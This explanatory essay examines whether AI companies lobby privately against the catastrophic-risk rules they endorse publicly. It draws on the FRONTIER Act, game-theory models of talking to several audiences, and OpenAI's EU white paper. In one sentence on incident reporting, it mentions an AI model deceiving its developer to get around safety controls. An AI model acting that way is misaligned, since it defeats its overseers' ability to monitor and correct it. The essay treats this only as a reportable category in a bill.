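# Gaps between what AI companies say publicly about catastrophic risk and what they lobby for privately, and how to judge claims that cannot be verified

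## Public positions, private lobbying and what counts as a gap

Companies that build advanced AI systems lobby governments, as most large companies do, but they are unusual in warning that their own products are dangerous. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a column from the summer of 2026, described the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as agreeing in writing that the most powerful systems have dangerous cyber and bioweapon capabilities and need regulation soon. The worst of these dangers are usually called catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that an AI system contributes to mass death or very large damage. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the most advanced systems, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

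Much lobbying happens out of sight, and from time to time someone who follows AI policy closely claims that the private version differs from the public one. People who deal with a company in Washington or Brussels have told this person that the company is more opposed to regulation in private than its public statements suggest. Asked to go on the record, with a meeting and a quotation, they refuse. (One forum comment about Anthropic and other companies is of exactly this kind.)

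Nobody outside those conversations can check the claim. Dismissing it for that reason would be rash, because the people best placed to know may also have the most to lose if someone quotes them. But before anyone can judge the claim, they need to know what it means. "More opposed to regulation in private" could describe a company that endorses a law at a hearing and then works to defeat it, or one whose lawyers dislike a single definition in the text.

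### The rules in dispute

Most of the argument in the United States is about four kinds of rule, and the FRONTIER Act contains all of them. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the act. In June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft, which is bill text circulated for comment before it is introduced. They then split up the draft, and the FRONTIER Act was introduced as a separate bill on July 23, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

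The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes proposed transparency duties for AI developers. Any company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents. If it also took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years, it would have to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

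The bill requires two kinds of outside audit. Once a year, a company with such a plan must hire an independent auditor to check that it is following the plan. A company could pass this audit with a weak plan, as long as it followed it fully. The largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also retain a licensed verification organization to judge whether the plan itself is good enough.

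The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding.

Preemption is a federal law's power to override state laws on the same subject. The July version of the bill would stop states from putting new duties on AI developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. Only the Illinois law requires outside audits, which IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies as its main difference from the other two. Trahan has since changed her position. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a November 19 summary that calls for "floor preemption",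 under which the federal law overrides only state laws that are less protective. Obernolte had not signed on to her changes by December 1, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The law firm Crowell & Moring's survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two proposals that go further. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced development until a new safety agency exists. A planned bill would require companies to keep the technical means to shut down their systems. Neither was law at the start of December 2026.

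### How a company reaches lawmakers

Testimony is the most visible channel. A chief executive who appears before a congressional committee usually does so in public and leaves a transcript, but what a lobbyist tells a senator's staff the week before leaves no such record. The hearing may be the smaller part of the effort. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, was due before House and Senate panels in early December 2026, and Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia had meanwhile sought Democratic lobbyists and outside counsel.

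Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a blueprint for AI rules in April 2026. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, treats it as one more effort to influence policy, alongside meetings with lawmakers and political spending. Position letters, in which a company tells a legislator or governor what it thinks of a particular bill, are only sometimes made public.

The public sees very little of lobbying meetings. Chalfant calls tech executives "fixtures on Capitol Hill", and spending figures give some sense of the scale of lobbying. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Those figures measure Anthropic's lobbying effort, but not what its people asked for in meetings.

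A company can also give congressional offices draft bill text. Anthropic did this in 2026, and its head of federal affairs said the draft had gone to "a small number of congressional offices", in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Bill text is the most informative thing a company sends because it has to specify who must do what. Outsiders normally see it only if somebody leaks it.

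Surrogates, including trade associations, political committees and groups that companies fund, argue for a company's interest without speaking in its name. Much of what they do is public. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council both supported the June discussion draft. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a December panel at which the head of another association, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, argued for one national standard. Even when surrogates' statements are public, it is often unclear whose views they express. An association speaks for many firms at once, so its endorsement is weak evidence of what any one member wants.

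Lawmakers ask companies for their views, so private contact is not suspicious in itself. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that Obernolte and Trahan sought feedback on their draft before introducing it, and their op-ed, which Hendrix quotes, listed "frontier labs" among the people they hoped to hear from. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Chalfant that governments are so short of AI expertise that they often don't know what to ask. Jeff Hauser, who runs the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, agreed that government should gather as much information from companies as it can, but wants AI companies to be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". Both men support companies talking to officials, but they disagree about how much those talks should shape the drafting.

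Accounts of these conversations often come from anonymous sources. Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), a Reuters story, relied on a Senate aide and a lobbyist to report that senators were debating a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the same draft would override state AI laws. Anonymity alone shouldn't disqualify a claim, because without anonymous sources the public would know almost nothing about how such bills take shape. The aide and the lobbyist also described specific provisions, which readers could check against later text of the bill.

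### Fearing the technology and backing a bill

People often confuse the question of whether a company's leaders believe AI is dangerous with the question of which rules the company supports.

The three chief executives in the Axios column agree on the danger but want different kinds of oversight. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block releases from the day it opens. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a body like FINRA, which oversees US brokerages. Industry would fund it, the federal government would supervise it, and its reviews would start out voluntary but might later become a condition of sale. Altman wants a US-led forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies. If Congress took up Amodei's proposal, either of the other two could oppose it without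 having changed his mind about the danger.

A company could also back strict rules while privately thinking the danger is overblown. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while startups would struggle. It adds that critics fear rules that entrench the biggest firms. Whether a company supports or opposes regulation is therefore poor evidence of whether its fear is sincere.

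One bill can also add some regulations while blocking others. The June draft would have made the largest developers hire licensed auditors every six months. It would also have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) sets out. To tell whether a trade association that endorsed this draft was for or against regulation, one would have to know which clause it cared about. Similarly, supporting AI regulation doesn't necessarily mean supporting the bill. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker in Utah, wants AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, and he thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He still objects to the three-year freeze, telling the panel Keith covered that "three years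 is a lifetime in AI."

### Four tests for a gap

A company's public position is what it says on the record about risk or a rule. Its private engagement is what its staff or agents say or send to officials without publishing it. There is a gap when the two address the same question, date from the same time, come from the same speaker (or from people with the same authority to speak for the company), and differ in substance rather than tone. Substance here means what the law would require, and of whom.

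In March, the chief executive of Halden, an invented company, publishes an essay saying that a government agency should be able to block dangerous models. Over the summer the company comes to think that judges should decide instead, and in September its lobbyist tells a Senate office so. The two statements don't count as a gap, because Halden changed its mind between them. But if Halden is still sending reporters the March essay in September as its current view, it is saying one thing publicly while lobbying for another, and the gap is real.

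Suppose Halden says in public that developers should face audits every six months, but tells a congressional aide that it would accept one a year if that gets the bill through. This is a compromise offer. It doesn't count as a gap because the two statements address different questions: which law would be best, and what is the least Halden would accept. That explanation is less convincing if nobody was resisting six-monthly audits and Halden proposed the weaker version unprompted.

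Disputes over drafting are harder to sort. Halden publicly supports incident reporting but privately asks for a narrower definition of "incident". The FRONTIER Act counts a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls as an incident, unless the deception happens during an evaluation designed to provoke it. If Halden had asked for that exception, the difference would fail the test of substance, because companies would still have to report the deception that matters. The rule would have kept its name but lost most of its content if Halden had asked to count only incidents involving deaths. A fair way to tell such requests apart is to list the events or companies that the rule would stop covering.

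The test of authority deals with disagreement inside a company. If a Halden researcher tells an official over dinner that outside audits are a waste of time, while the company's policy chief is publicly asking for them, the official has learned only the researcher's opinion. A lobbyist acting on Halden's instructions would be speaking for the company, and so would a trade association delivering a message from Halden. Real cases can be unclear. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, reported that one of Anthropic's advisers had pushed against a US technology deal with Gulf states, but an adviser may be speaking for the company or only for himself.

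Much of the difference people notice between a company's public and private positions is tone. In a public letter, Halden says that it "supports the goals" of a bill and attaches five amendments. Its lobbyist tells a staffer that the bill is a mess and hands over the same five amendments. The staffer could honestly report that Halden is much more hostile in private, but there would be no gap, because Halden requested the same changes both times. The claim that a company is "more opposed to regulation" in private may well be true, but unless someone specifies the rule, the date, the speaker and the request, nobody can tell whether it describes a gap or a difference in tone.

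A company can also lobby privately for more regulation than it supports publicly, which critics of the industry don't expect. In May 2025 Albergotti reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress to vote against a federal bill that would have preempted state AI laws. That lobbying was meant to keep more regulation possible, and the report of it relied on unnamed sources, as the damaging claims do. Whether this was a gap depends on what Anthropic was saying publicly about preemption that month. Anthropic declined to comment for the story.

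Companies and governments can also be more alarmed in private than in public. Axios reported that the Trump administration championed deregulation in public while its officials admitted privately that a completely hands-off approach was untenable. The public and private positions addressed the same question in the same period, and they differed in substance. It is less clear whether the officials spoke for the administration, since "officials" could mean a cabinet secretary or two aides. Unusually, there was also firmer evidence than private remarks, because the government had already intervened twice that summer to restrict or delay access to new models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's.

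## Why companies tell different audiences different things

An AI company depends on people who want opposite things from it. It needs safety-minded researchers to join, and it needs a White House that dislikes AI regulation to leave it alone. A statement that pleases one can alienate the other, so the company is tempted to tell each audience what it wants to hear. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s and have found that private talk is sometimes more honest than public talk.

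### Who is listening

Voters and the press reward a company for seeming careful. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said their most advanced models were dangerous and asked for independent testing before release. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, experts, analysts and former government evaluators thought the companies wanted public favor and a chance to set the terms of their own safety checks.

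Safety-minded staff can quit publicly. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, did so that month in a post on X that called for a pause in development. To keep people like him, a company has to persuade them that it takes the danger seriously and would accept limits on itself.

Investors want uninterrupted growth, which gives companies a reason to tell them that regulation will be light. But Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told the AP that the companies seem to be using calls for caution to win investors over before they go public, since the biggest firms can then present themselves as the safest investments. Business customers want a product that will still be on sale next year, so they would rather hear that the danger is under control.

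Legislators choose whom to consult, and a company that seems constructive is more likely to see a bill early. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, was in Washington that September to meet lawmakers, and according to NDTV Profit, he said OpenAI would support bipartisan proposals on catastrophic risk. The day before, President Trump had dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as "a hoax" and belittled the two companies' push to slow down. His administration had also restricted or delayed access to both companies' new models that summer. A company gains most with the White House by seeming unlikely to obstruct it.

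Other industries have the same problem. In 1970 Ford's president, Lee Iacocca, warned that the Clean Air Act "could prevent continued production of automobiles". In *Do Corporations Cry Wolf?*, Coleman cites this as a prime example of a company exaggerating the cost of a rule, and he proposes checking such warnings against what companies tell their investors. His test case, described in *Two Audiences, Two Stories* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015), is a federal rule that requires oil companies to blend in renewable fuels. The method is good because an executive who really expects a rule to close the company's factories should tell investors, who can sue if he misleads them.

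### Cheap talk with one listener and with two

Much of what a company tells these audiences is what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and that the receiver cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that the sender of such messages reports only a rough range, and that a sensible listener learns more when the two sides want similar things.

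A company that wants a slightly weaker rule than a legislator does will inflate any precise cost estimate, so the legislator can't take a figure like "$14 million" at face value. But the company won't call a cheap rule ruinous, because the legislator might then drop the rule altogether, and the company wants some version of it. The legislator can therefore still believe a rough claim such as "cheap" or "ruinous". In a standard numerical model of this situation, where outcomes run from 0 to 1, even rough claims become uninformative once the two sides' preferred outcomes are 0.25 apart.

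Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, added a second receiver. In their model, a sender knows which of two situations is real. Two receivers each choose between two actions, and each wants the action that fits the situation. The sender's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from the two receivers' choices. The model doesn't include reputation or any penalty for lying.

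Halden, the invented company from the previous section, can play the sender. In situation 1 it could accept a strict bill, and in situation 2 it wants the bill's main requirements removed. A researcher with a job offer from Halden will join if she thinks situation 1 is real and decline otherwise. A White House official who dislikes regulation will help Halden if he thinks situation 2 is real and refuse to deal with it otherwise. In both situations, Halden wants the researcher to join and the official to help.

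The researcher is worth 3 to Halden in situation 1 but only 1 in situation 2, since a recruit who joined under a false impression will probably leave when she finds out. The official's help is worth 3 in situation 2, when Halden wants the bill gutted, and 1 in situation 1. (All these numbers are made up for illustration.)

In private, Halden will always tell the researcher that it supports the bill and the official that it opposes it, so both should ignore what it says. In public, Halden has to give them the same answer. In situation 1, a public lie would gain the official's help, worth 1, but lose the researcher, worth 3. In situation 2, a lie would gain the researcher, worth 1, but lose the official's help, worth 3. Halden does better by telling the truth in both situations, so both listeners can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. They suggest it may apply to a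 firm facing both bond raters and a union, because the firm wants a high rating from one and low wage demands from the other.

Let a₁ and a₂ be what the sender gains in situations 1 and 2 when the first receiver knows the truth rather than believing the opposite. Let b₁ and b₂ be what the sender gains when the second receiver does. A negative number means the sender would rather that receiver got it wrong. A receiver can believe a private statement if both of her numbers are positive. Both receivers can believe a public statement if a₁ + b₁ and a₂ + b₂ are each at least zero. This gives five cases, shown here with invented numbers.

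| Case | a₁, a₂ | b₁, b₂ | Sums | Believable in private to | Believable in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | 3, 5 | both | yes |
| One-sided discipline | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | 1, 5 | first only | yes |
| Mutual discipline | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | neither | yes |
| Subversion | 2, 2 | −5, 3 | −3, 5 | first only | no |
| No communication | 3, −1 | −5, 3 | −2, 2 | neither | no |

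People who distrust private meetings tend to forget about subversion, in which a company would tell one audience the truth in private but can't be believed when a second audience is listening. Suppose Halden knows whether its new model is dangerous. It wants a government testing lab to know the truth, because the lab can help it handle any danger. But a group of investors will sell if they learn that the model is dangerous, which would cost Halden 5. Halden will therefore tell the lab the truth in private but call the model safe in public whether or not it is. If the sale would cost only 1, Halden's wish to inform the lab would outweigh its wish to mislead the investors, and its public statements would become believable, which is called one-sided discipline. Farrell and Gibbons give treaty talks as an example of subversion, since negotiators who had to say everything in public might only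 posture.

The condition implies that a sender who would be honest with each audience separately would also be honest with both together, but the reverse doesn't hold. The first implication depends on there being only two possible situations. In *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, McLean (2008) allowed three and found cases where private messages convey information but no public message is believable.

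A sender may also prefer to stay vague. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion. Both will stay as long as neither knows who is getting it, so the boss tells them nothing. Halden is in the same position if the researcher would join and the official would help without hearing anything from it. Silence then brings Halden 4 in either situation, against 3 for honest public talk. Farrell and Gibbons would expect such a sender to avoid speaking in public, though it might still offer meaningless private assurances. They leave open what a listener should conclude when someone tells her in private what he could have said in public. That question matters for judging lobbying, but answering it would take a richer model than theirs.

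### Later models and laboratory tests

Goltsman and Pavlov's *How to talk to multiple audiences* (2011) replaced the two situations with a continuous scale. In their model, a sender speaking in public should act as if facing one listener whose views are the average of the two receivers' views. If one receiver wants an outcome half a scale higher than the sender does and the other wants one half a scale lower, that average listener agrees with the sender exactly. The sender can then reveal everything in public, even though neither receiver could believe anything the sender said in private. But if one receiver agrees with the sender and the other is half a scale away, the sender can't communicate credibly in public but can reveal everything to the first receiver in private.

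They also found that a sender who uses both public and private messages can often convey more than a sender who uses only one kind. So a company that tells a Senate office something absent from its public letter may be communicating honestly, and there is a gap only if the two statements conflict.

The advantage of public talk is clearer when a proposer needs votes. *Going Public* (Du, Li and Xu, 2026) studies someone who needs a certain number of votes to get a project approved. In private, the proposer tells each voter whatever is most likely to win that vote, so the voter learns nothing beyond the fact that the project was proposed. Public talk works at least as well for the proposer. It can work better when two voters each share some interests with the proposer but conflict with each other, because openly siding with one earns that voter's trust. A committee member who hears from a company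 in private that a bill suits his district perfectly might therefore ask what it told members from other districts.

*(Good and Bad) Reputation for a Servant of Two Masters* (Bar-Isaac and Deb, 2013) models someone who works over many periods for two audiences with opposed tastes. When both audiences see everything, concern for reputation can support a compromise that both value, and it never leaves the worker worse off. When each sees only part of the work, the worker is tempted to please each separately, at some loss. Each audience expects this, so concern for reputation can only hurt the worker. By this reasoning, a company loses something by keeping its lobbying private, since officials and employees may assume the worst about what they can't see. Publishing its letters to legislators could avoid some of that loss.

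Laboratory tests support the main ideas, with some odd results. Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, had 48 Princeton students play all five of the Farrell and Gibbons cases for money. In the mutual-discipline game, senders told the truth 43 percent of the time when alone with one receiver, 63 percent when alone with the other, and 94 percent when addressing both together. In the subversion game, adding a receiver whose interests clashed with the sender's reduced truth-telling from 97 to 80 percent, a smaller drop than the predicted fall to 50 percent. In all ten comparisons between one receiver and two, senders changed their behavior in the predicted direction, or kept it the same where no change was predicted.

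Receivers did so in eight of the ten. In the one-sided discipline game, senders told the truth 92 percent of the time, but the receiver whose interests conflicted with theirs believed them only 17 percent of the time. Battaglini and Makarov think these receivers looked at their own conflict with the sender and overlooked the other receiver, whose presence kept the sender honest. Someone who already distrusts AI companies could make the same mistake about a public commitment that a company would lose a lot by faking.

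*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues, 2013) also found that speaking publicly makes senders more truthful, but the effect was much weaker than predicted. In Li and Peeters's *Cheap talk with multiple strategically interacting audiences*, players acting as an established firm had a reason to understate the size of a market to two possible entrants, but their messages still carried true information. The size of these effects may not carry over from students playing for about $30 to professional lobbyists.

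### When a gap pays

A request to change a bill isn't quite cheap talk, because if a legislator adopts Halden's amendment, the law changes no matter what anyone believes about Halden. Farrell and Gibbons make a similar exception for reported profits, which directly affect how much tax a firm owes. The models above also assume that private messages stay private, but in Washington they sometimes become public.

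Suppose that Halden publicly supports a strict bill but privately asks for an amendment that weakens it. Let w be the amendment's value to Halden, q the probability that the private request leaks, and L Halden's loss if it does. Halden gains on average from taking both positions when w is greater than qL. For example, if w is 10 and L is 40, it gains as long as q is below 0.25. This assumes that Halden keeps the amendment after a leak. If a leak also kills the amendment, Halden gets the 10 only when nothing leaks, and the limit on q falls to 0.20.

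The risk of a leak grows with the number of offices that receive the request. If each congressional office has a 3 percent chance of leaking, independently of the others, the total risk is 24 percent with nine offices and 26 percent with ten. At ten, Halden no longer benefits from the gap between its public statements and its private request. A written request is riskier than a spoken one because a reporter can print a document but has to take someone's word for a remark. The risk also rises when the people who receive the request, or Halden's own employees, strongly support the rule it would weaken.

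L, the loss from exposure, depends on what Halden has promised. A company that has told recruits and the public for years that it wants strict rules has more to lose than one that has always opposed them. The loss is larger if the leak comes just before a stock market listing, or if the contradiction is simple enough to fit in a headline. It is smaller if everyone already assumes that companies lobby against what they say in public. So the companies that call most loudly for regulation may have the strongest reason to keep their private lobbying consistent with their public statements, if they think a leak is reasonably likely.

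Some people also dislike lying, whatever the odds of getting caught. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk to messages that can't be false. If a lobbyist dislikes lying, w has to make up for that dislike as well.

### Gaps that nobody planned

A company's founder, policy team, lawyers and outside lobbyists can contradict each other without anyone intending to deceive. The explanations above overlook this because they treat the company as a single strategist.

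A gap between a company's public and private positions may be hard to avoid when executives write about policy faster than their staff can work out the details. Halden's founder, for example, might publish an essay calling for independent inspectors inside every AI company without showing it to the policy team first. When a Senate office calls to ask about it, nobody has decided who would choose the inspectors or what they could see, so the lobbyist gives the most cautious version. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside companies. Conrad Stosz, who chairs a forum of AI evaluators and used to lead the federal government's AI testing center, told the AP that it was "a little ambiguous what embedded evaluators means". Even his forum had questions about what Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted.

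Incentives inside the policy team can have the same effect more slowly. It is much easier to count the bills a lobbyist stopped or softened than to credit her for a good law that ten other groups also backed. If Halden judges its policy staff by how many bills they stop or soften, they will drift toward opposing legislation even if nobody tells them to. Staff may also guess what their bosses would want and lobby for it without checking.

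Contractors can also create a gap between what a company says publicly and what it lobbies for. If Halden tells an outside lobbying firm only to "fix the audit clause," the firm might contradict Halden's essay by reusing arguments from its work for other clients, including the claim that audits burden innovation.

These are still gaps by the tests in the previous section, as long as the lobbyist was speaking for the company, but they aren't lies. The innocent explanation becomes less plausible over time, though. Once a legislator's office or a reporter has pointed out the contradiction to Halden's leaders, the leaders can correct it in an afternoon, so if it continues for another six months, they have probably chosen it.

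### Good reasons to ask for less

A company may privately ask for a weaker rule because it thinks the stronger one can't pass. When Lehane listed the federal proposals that OpenAI supported, from the Obernolte–Trahan framework to a Senate plan still taking shape, he described the approach as "Whatever we can get through." That was reasonable when Congress was about to leave Washington and the president opposed any guardrails. Trying to get a bill passed also explains some secrecy, because a negotiator who announces the least she would accept will get exactly that. But a company can give the same excuse when it helped make the stronger bill unpassable. The explanation is more convincing if legislators were resisting the stronger version before the company asked for the weaker one.

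Fear of the executive branch is another honest reason. A company could support the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend dangerous models and still not want to give it to an administration whose president has been mocking the company on social media. Saying so in public would probably make things worse, so secrecy makes sense here too. A company with this worry should be willing to accept the same power with stronger safeguards, such as quick review by a court, so one that rejects every version is objecting to the power itself.

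Another explanation is that companies know things about their systems that legislative staff don't, and some draft provisions are unworkable. Andrew Strait, who recently left Britain's AI Security Institute, told the AP that there are no universal standards for testing AI safety and security, unlike in aviation or finance. A company could fairly object to a clause that requires audits against a standard nobody has written. But this explains secrecy less well than the other two explanations do, because a company can usually publish its objection to an unworkable clause along with a replacement. Independent engineers can then say whether the replacement still covers the same dangers.

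### The charge that alarm is itself lobbying

Some critics think the public warnings are the self-interested part. They argue that talk of catastrophe serves the biggest companies because it leads to rules that hold back their rivals. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry, or its leading firms, bends regulation to its own benefit.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, has blamed calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He also criticizes tighter scrutiny of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money mainly from closed models, and both have warned policymakers about powerful open ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports the critics' worry that safety rules could entrench the largest companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the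 Federal Trade Commission, made a related charge when AI companies discussed working together on safety. He said they were "asking for barriers to entry", which sounded to him like "moat digging", and that he would be "deeply suspicious" of any request for an antitrust exemption.

Some of the companies' answers are better than others. Lehane said that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver and that airlines have long cooperated on safety. That addresses Ferguson's worry about an exemption but not his worry about barriers to entry. An Anthropic spokesperson told the AP that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, which shows consistency but doesn't rule out self-interest. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. This is better evidence than a statement because a pause costs money, although OpenAI decides when the pause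 ends.

Amodei's argument about open models is that once a developer releases the weights, it can't withdraw access, update the safeguards or stop misuse. This is true regardless of what Anthropic gains from saying it. OpenAI has an open model of its own and says it wants open source to develop within a national framework, but it hasn't explained how that would work.

One way to test a charge of regulatory capture is to check whom the rule would bind. The heaviest duties in the FRONTIER Act fall only on the largest developers, so they are a poor way to hold back startups. The charge is much stronger for limits on open weights, which would restrict researchers, small firms and Chinese competitors.

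In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a version of a state safety bill that required independent testing every six months and let the attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. Weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version with neither provision. OpenAI's choice would be strange if both companies were using safety rules to keep rivals out. It looks more like an ordinary wish to avoid costs. Anthropic's choice is consistent with sincere concern about safety, but also with a belief that it could meet the testing requirement more easily than others could.

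People who take the danger seriously make a different criticism. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told the AP that the companies' talk dissipates political will instead of using it. Stosz noted that the companies weren't asking for more oversight from the government's existing testing center, and were instead promising to set their own auditing terms and pick their own evaluators. Amodei had called that summer for a new government agency with the power to block releases, so Stosz's point holds for the existing center but not for government oversight in general. The critics have interests too. Sacks invests in technology companies, and Stosz now works for an organization that evaluates AI models.

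If AI companies warn about catastrophic risk to win rules that burden their rivals, as the capture charge holds, their lobbyists should be pushing for strict rules in private. If the warnings are insincere and the companies secretly oppose regulation, the lobbyists should be pushing for weak rules. A company could do both, by asking for strict limits on open models and lenient audits of its own models, but anyone who makes both accusations should say which clause each one is about.

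### From motive to evidence

Incentives can give readers reason to expect a gap before anyone reports one. When companies' audiences want opposite things, few people see the private requests, and exposure would do little harm, it would be surprising if no company ever told its audiences different things.

Motives alone can't show that a gap occurred. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind face much the same audiences, so a motive they share can't be used to identify which of them, if any, acted on it. Outsiders don't know w, q or L for any real request, and they can't see whether an executive refused to send one. Someone has to see a request to learn what a company asked for, and a lack of leaks doesn't rule out a gap, because the gaps that benefit a company most are the least likely to become public.

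## Two cases in which the private text came out

In two cases, outsiders have been able to read what an AI company sent to officials, rather than rely on someone's memory of a meeting. OpenAI gave European officials a seven-page paper on the EU's AI Act in September 2022, and Anthropic gave congressional offices a draft bill in 2026. Both texts contain requests that are in tension with the companies' public statements. The degree of tension depends on which statements a reader compares them with, and critics and companies have chosen different ones.

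### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. The 2022 drafts imposed heavy duties on "high risk" systems, including transparency, traceability and human oversight. Legislators had trouble classifying general-purpose systems, which customers can use for almost anything. OpenAI had two, the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator Dall-E 2. Some of the wording under discussion suggested that general-purpose systems were high risk regardless of how people used them.

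Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used records that TIME magazine obtained through freedom-of-information requests to describe OpenAI's response. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in Brussels for the first time. According to the official record, they worried that the Act would count general-purpose systems as high risk. An unnamed Commission source told TIME that officials came away thinking OpenAI feared "overregulation", though its staff hadn't said what rules they would prefer.

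Three months later, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a white paper that it didn't publish. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it wrote, though it acknowledged that people could use it in high-risk ways. OpenAI was concerned that the proposed language would cover all of its general-purpose systems by default.

The other requests were narrower. One proposed amendment would have made a generative system high risk if its output could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". OpenAI wanted legislators to drop it and rely on a different part of the Act, which required companies to label AI content and tell users they were dealing with a machine. It also wanted to be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without a possibly lengthy official assessment beforehand. And it asked for exceptions in education and employment, where the first draft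 treated every use as high risk. OpenAI argued that a system that drafts a job description, or exam questions for a teacher to sort through, should not count as high risk.

OpenAI got much of this. The text that the European Parliament approved on June 14, 2023 didn't treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk, and it left out the amendment on human-seeming output. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, said that a new exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Makers of large general models got a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks, preventing illegal content and disclosing whether they had trained on copyrighted material. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported creating this separate category.

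None of that shows that the white paper changed the law. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Google had also lobbied to reduce the burden on large AI providers. Both argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that set out to build products for high-risk uses, not on the makers of the underlying general models. Because all three companies sought similar changes, nobody can tell from the final wording how much any one of them influenced it. If OpenAI was hypocritical to ask for lighter duties on general models, so were Microsoft and Google, provided they were publicly calling for strict rules at the time.

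### Does the white paper contradict the testimony?

The paper became news because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been publicly campaigning for regulation. On May 16, 2023, he testified before the US Senate and proposed a government agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards." He then toured world capitals calling for global regulation. On June 20, TIME reported that OpenAI had been lobbying behind the scenes to weaken the most comprehensive AI law in the world.

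OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its views in September 2022, and that it had described how it released systems like GPT-3 safely and commented on the draft at the time. A spokesperson said that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then and that the company supported the EU's goal of safe AI. In its reply, OpenAI did not dispute any of the requests.

The charge passes the authority test set out earlier, because OpenAI put its name in the paper's title. It also passes the substance test, because the main request would have taken every general-purpose product OpenAI had out of the default high-risk class.

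It fails on timing because eight months separate the white paper from the testimony, and OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in between. Someone who expected future systems to be very dangerous could still have thought that GPT-3 and Dall-E 2 belonged in a low-risk class, and both views could have been right. To show a gap, a critic would need a public statement by OpenAI about the AI Act from the autumn of 2022, and Perrigo's story quotes none.

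At a later meeting on March 31, 2023, about six weeks before the testimony, an OpenAI employee told Commission officials that "learning by operating", which means releasing models and adjusting them as people use them, was "of great importance". That is in some tension with asking for a license before release. But the quoted parts of the official record describe a demonstration of ChatGPT's safety features and contain no request for a change in the law.

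The charge is also weak because the two statements address largely different questions. Altman was discussing who should be allowed to build and release the most powerful systems. The white paper was mostly about whether a text generator should carry heavy legal duties because somebody might use it to screen job applicants. A person can consistently want strict licensing for the most powerful systems and light rules for the rest.

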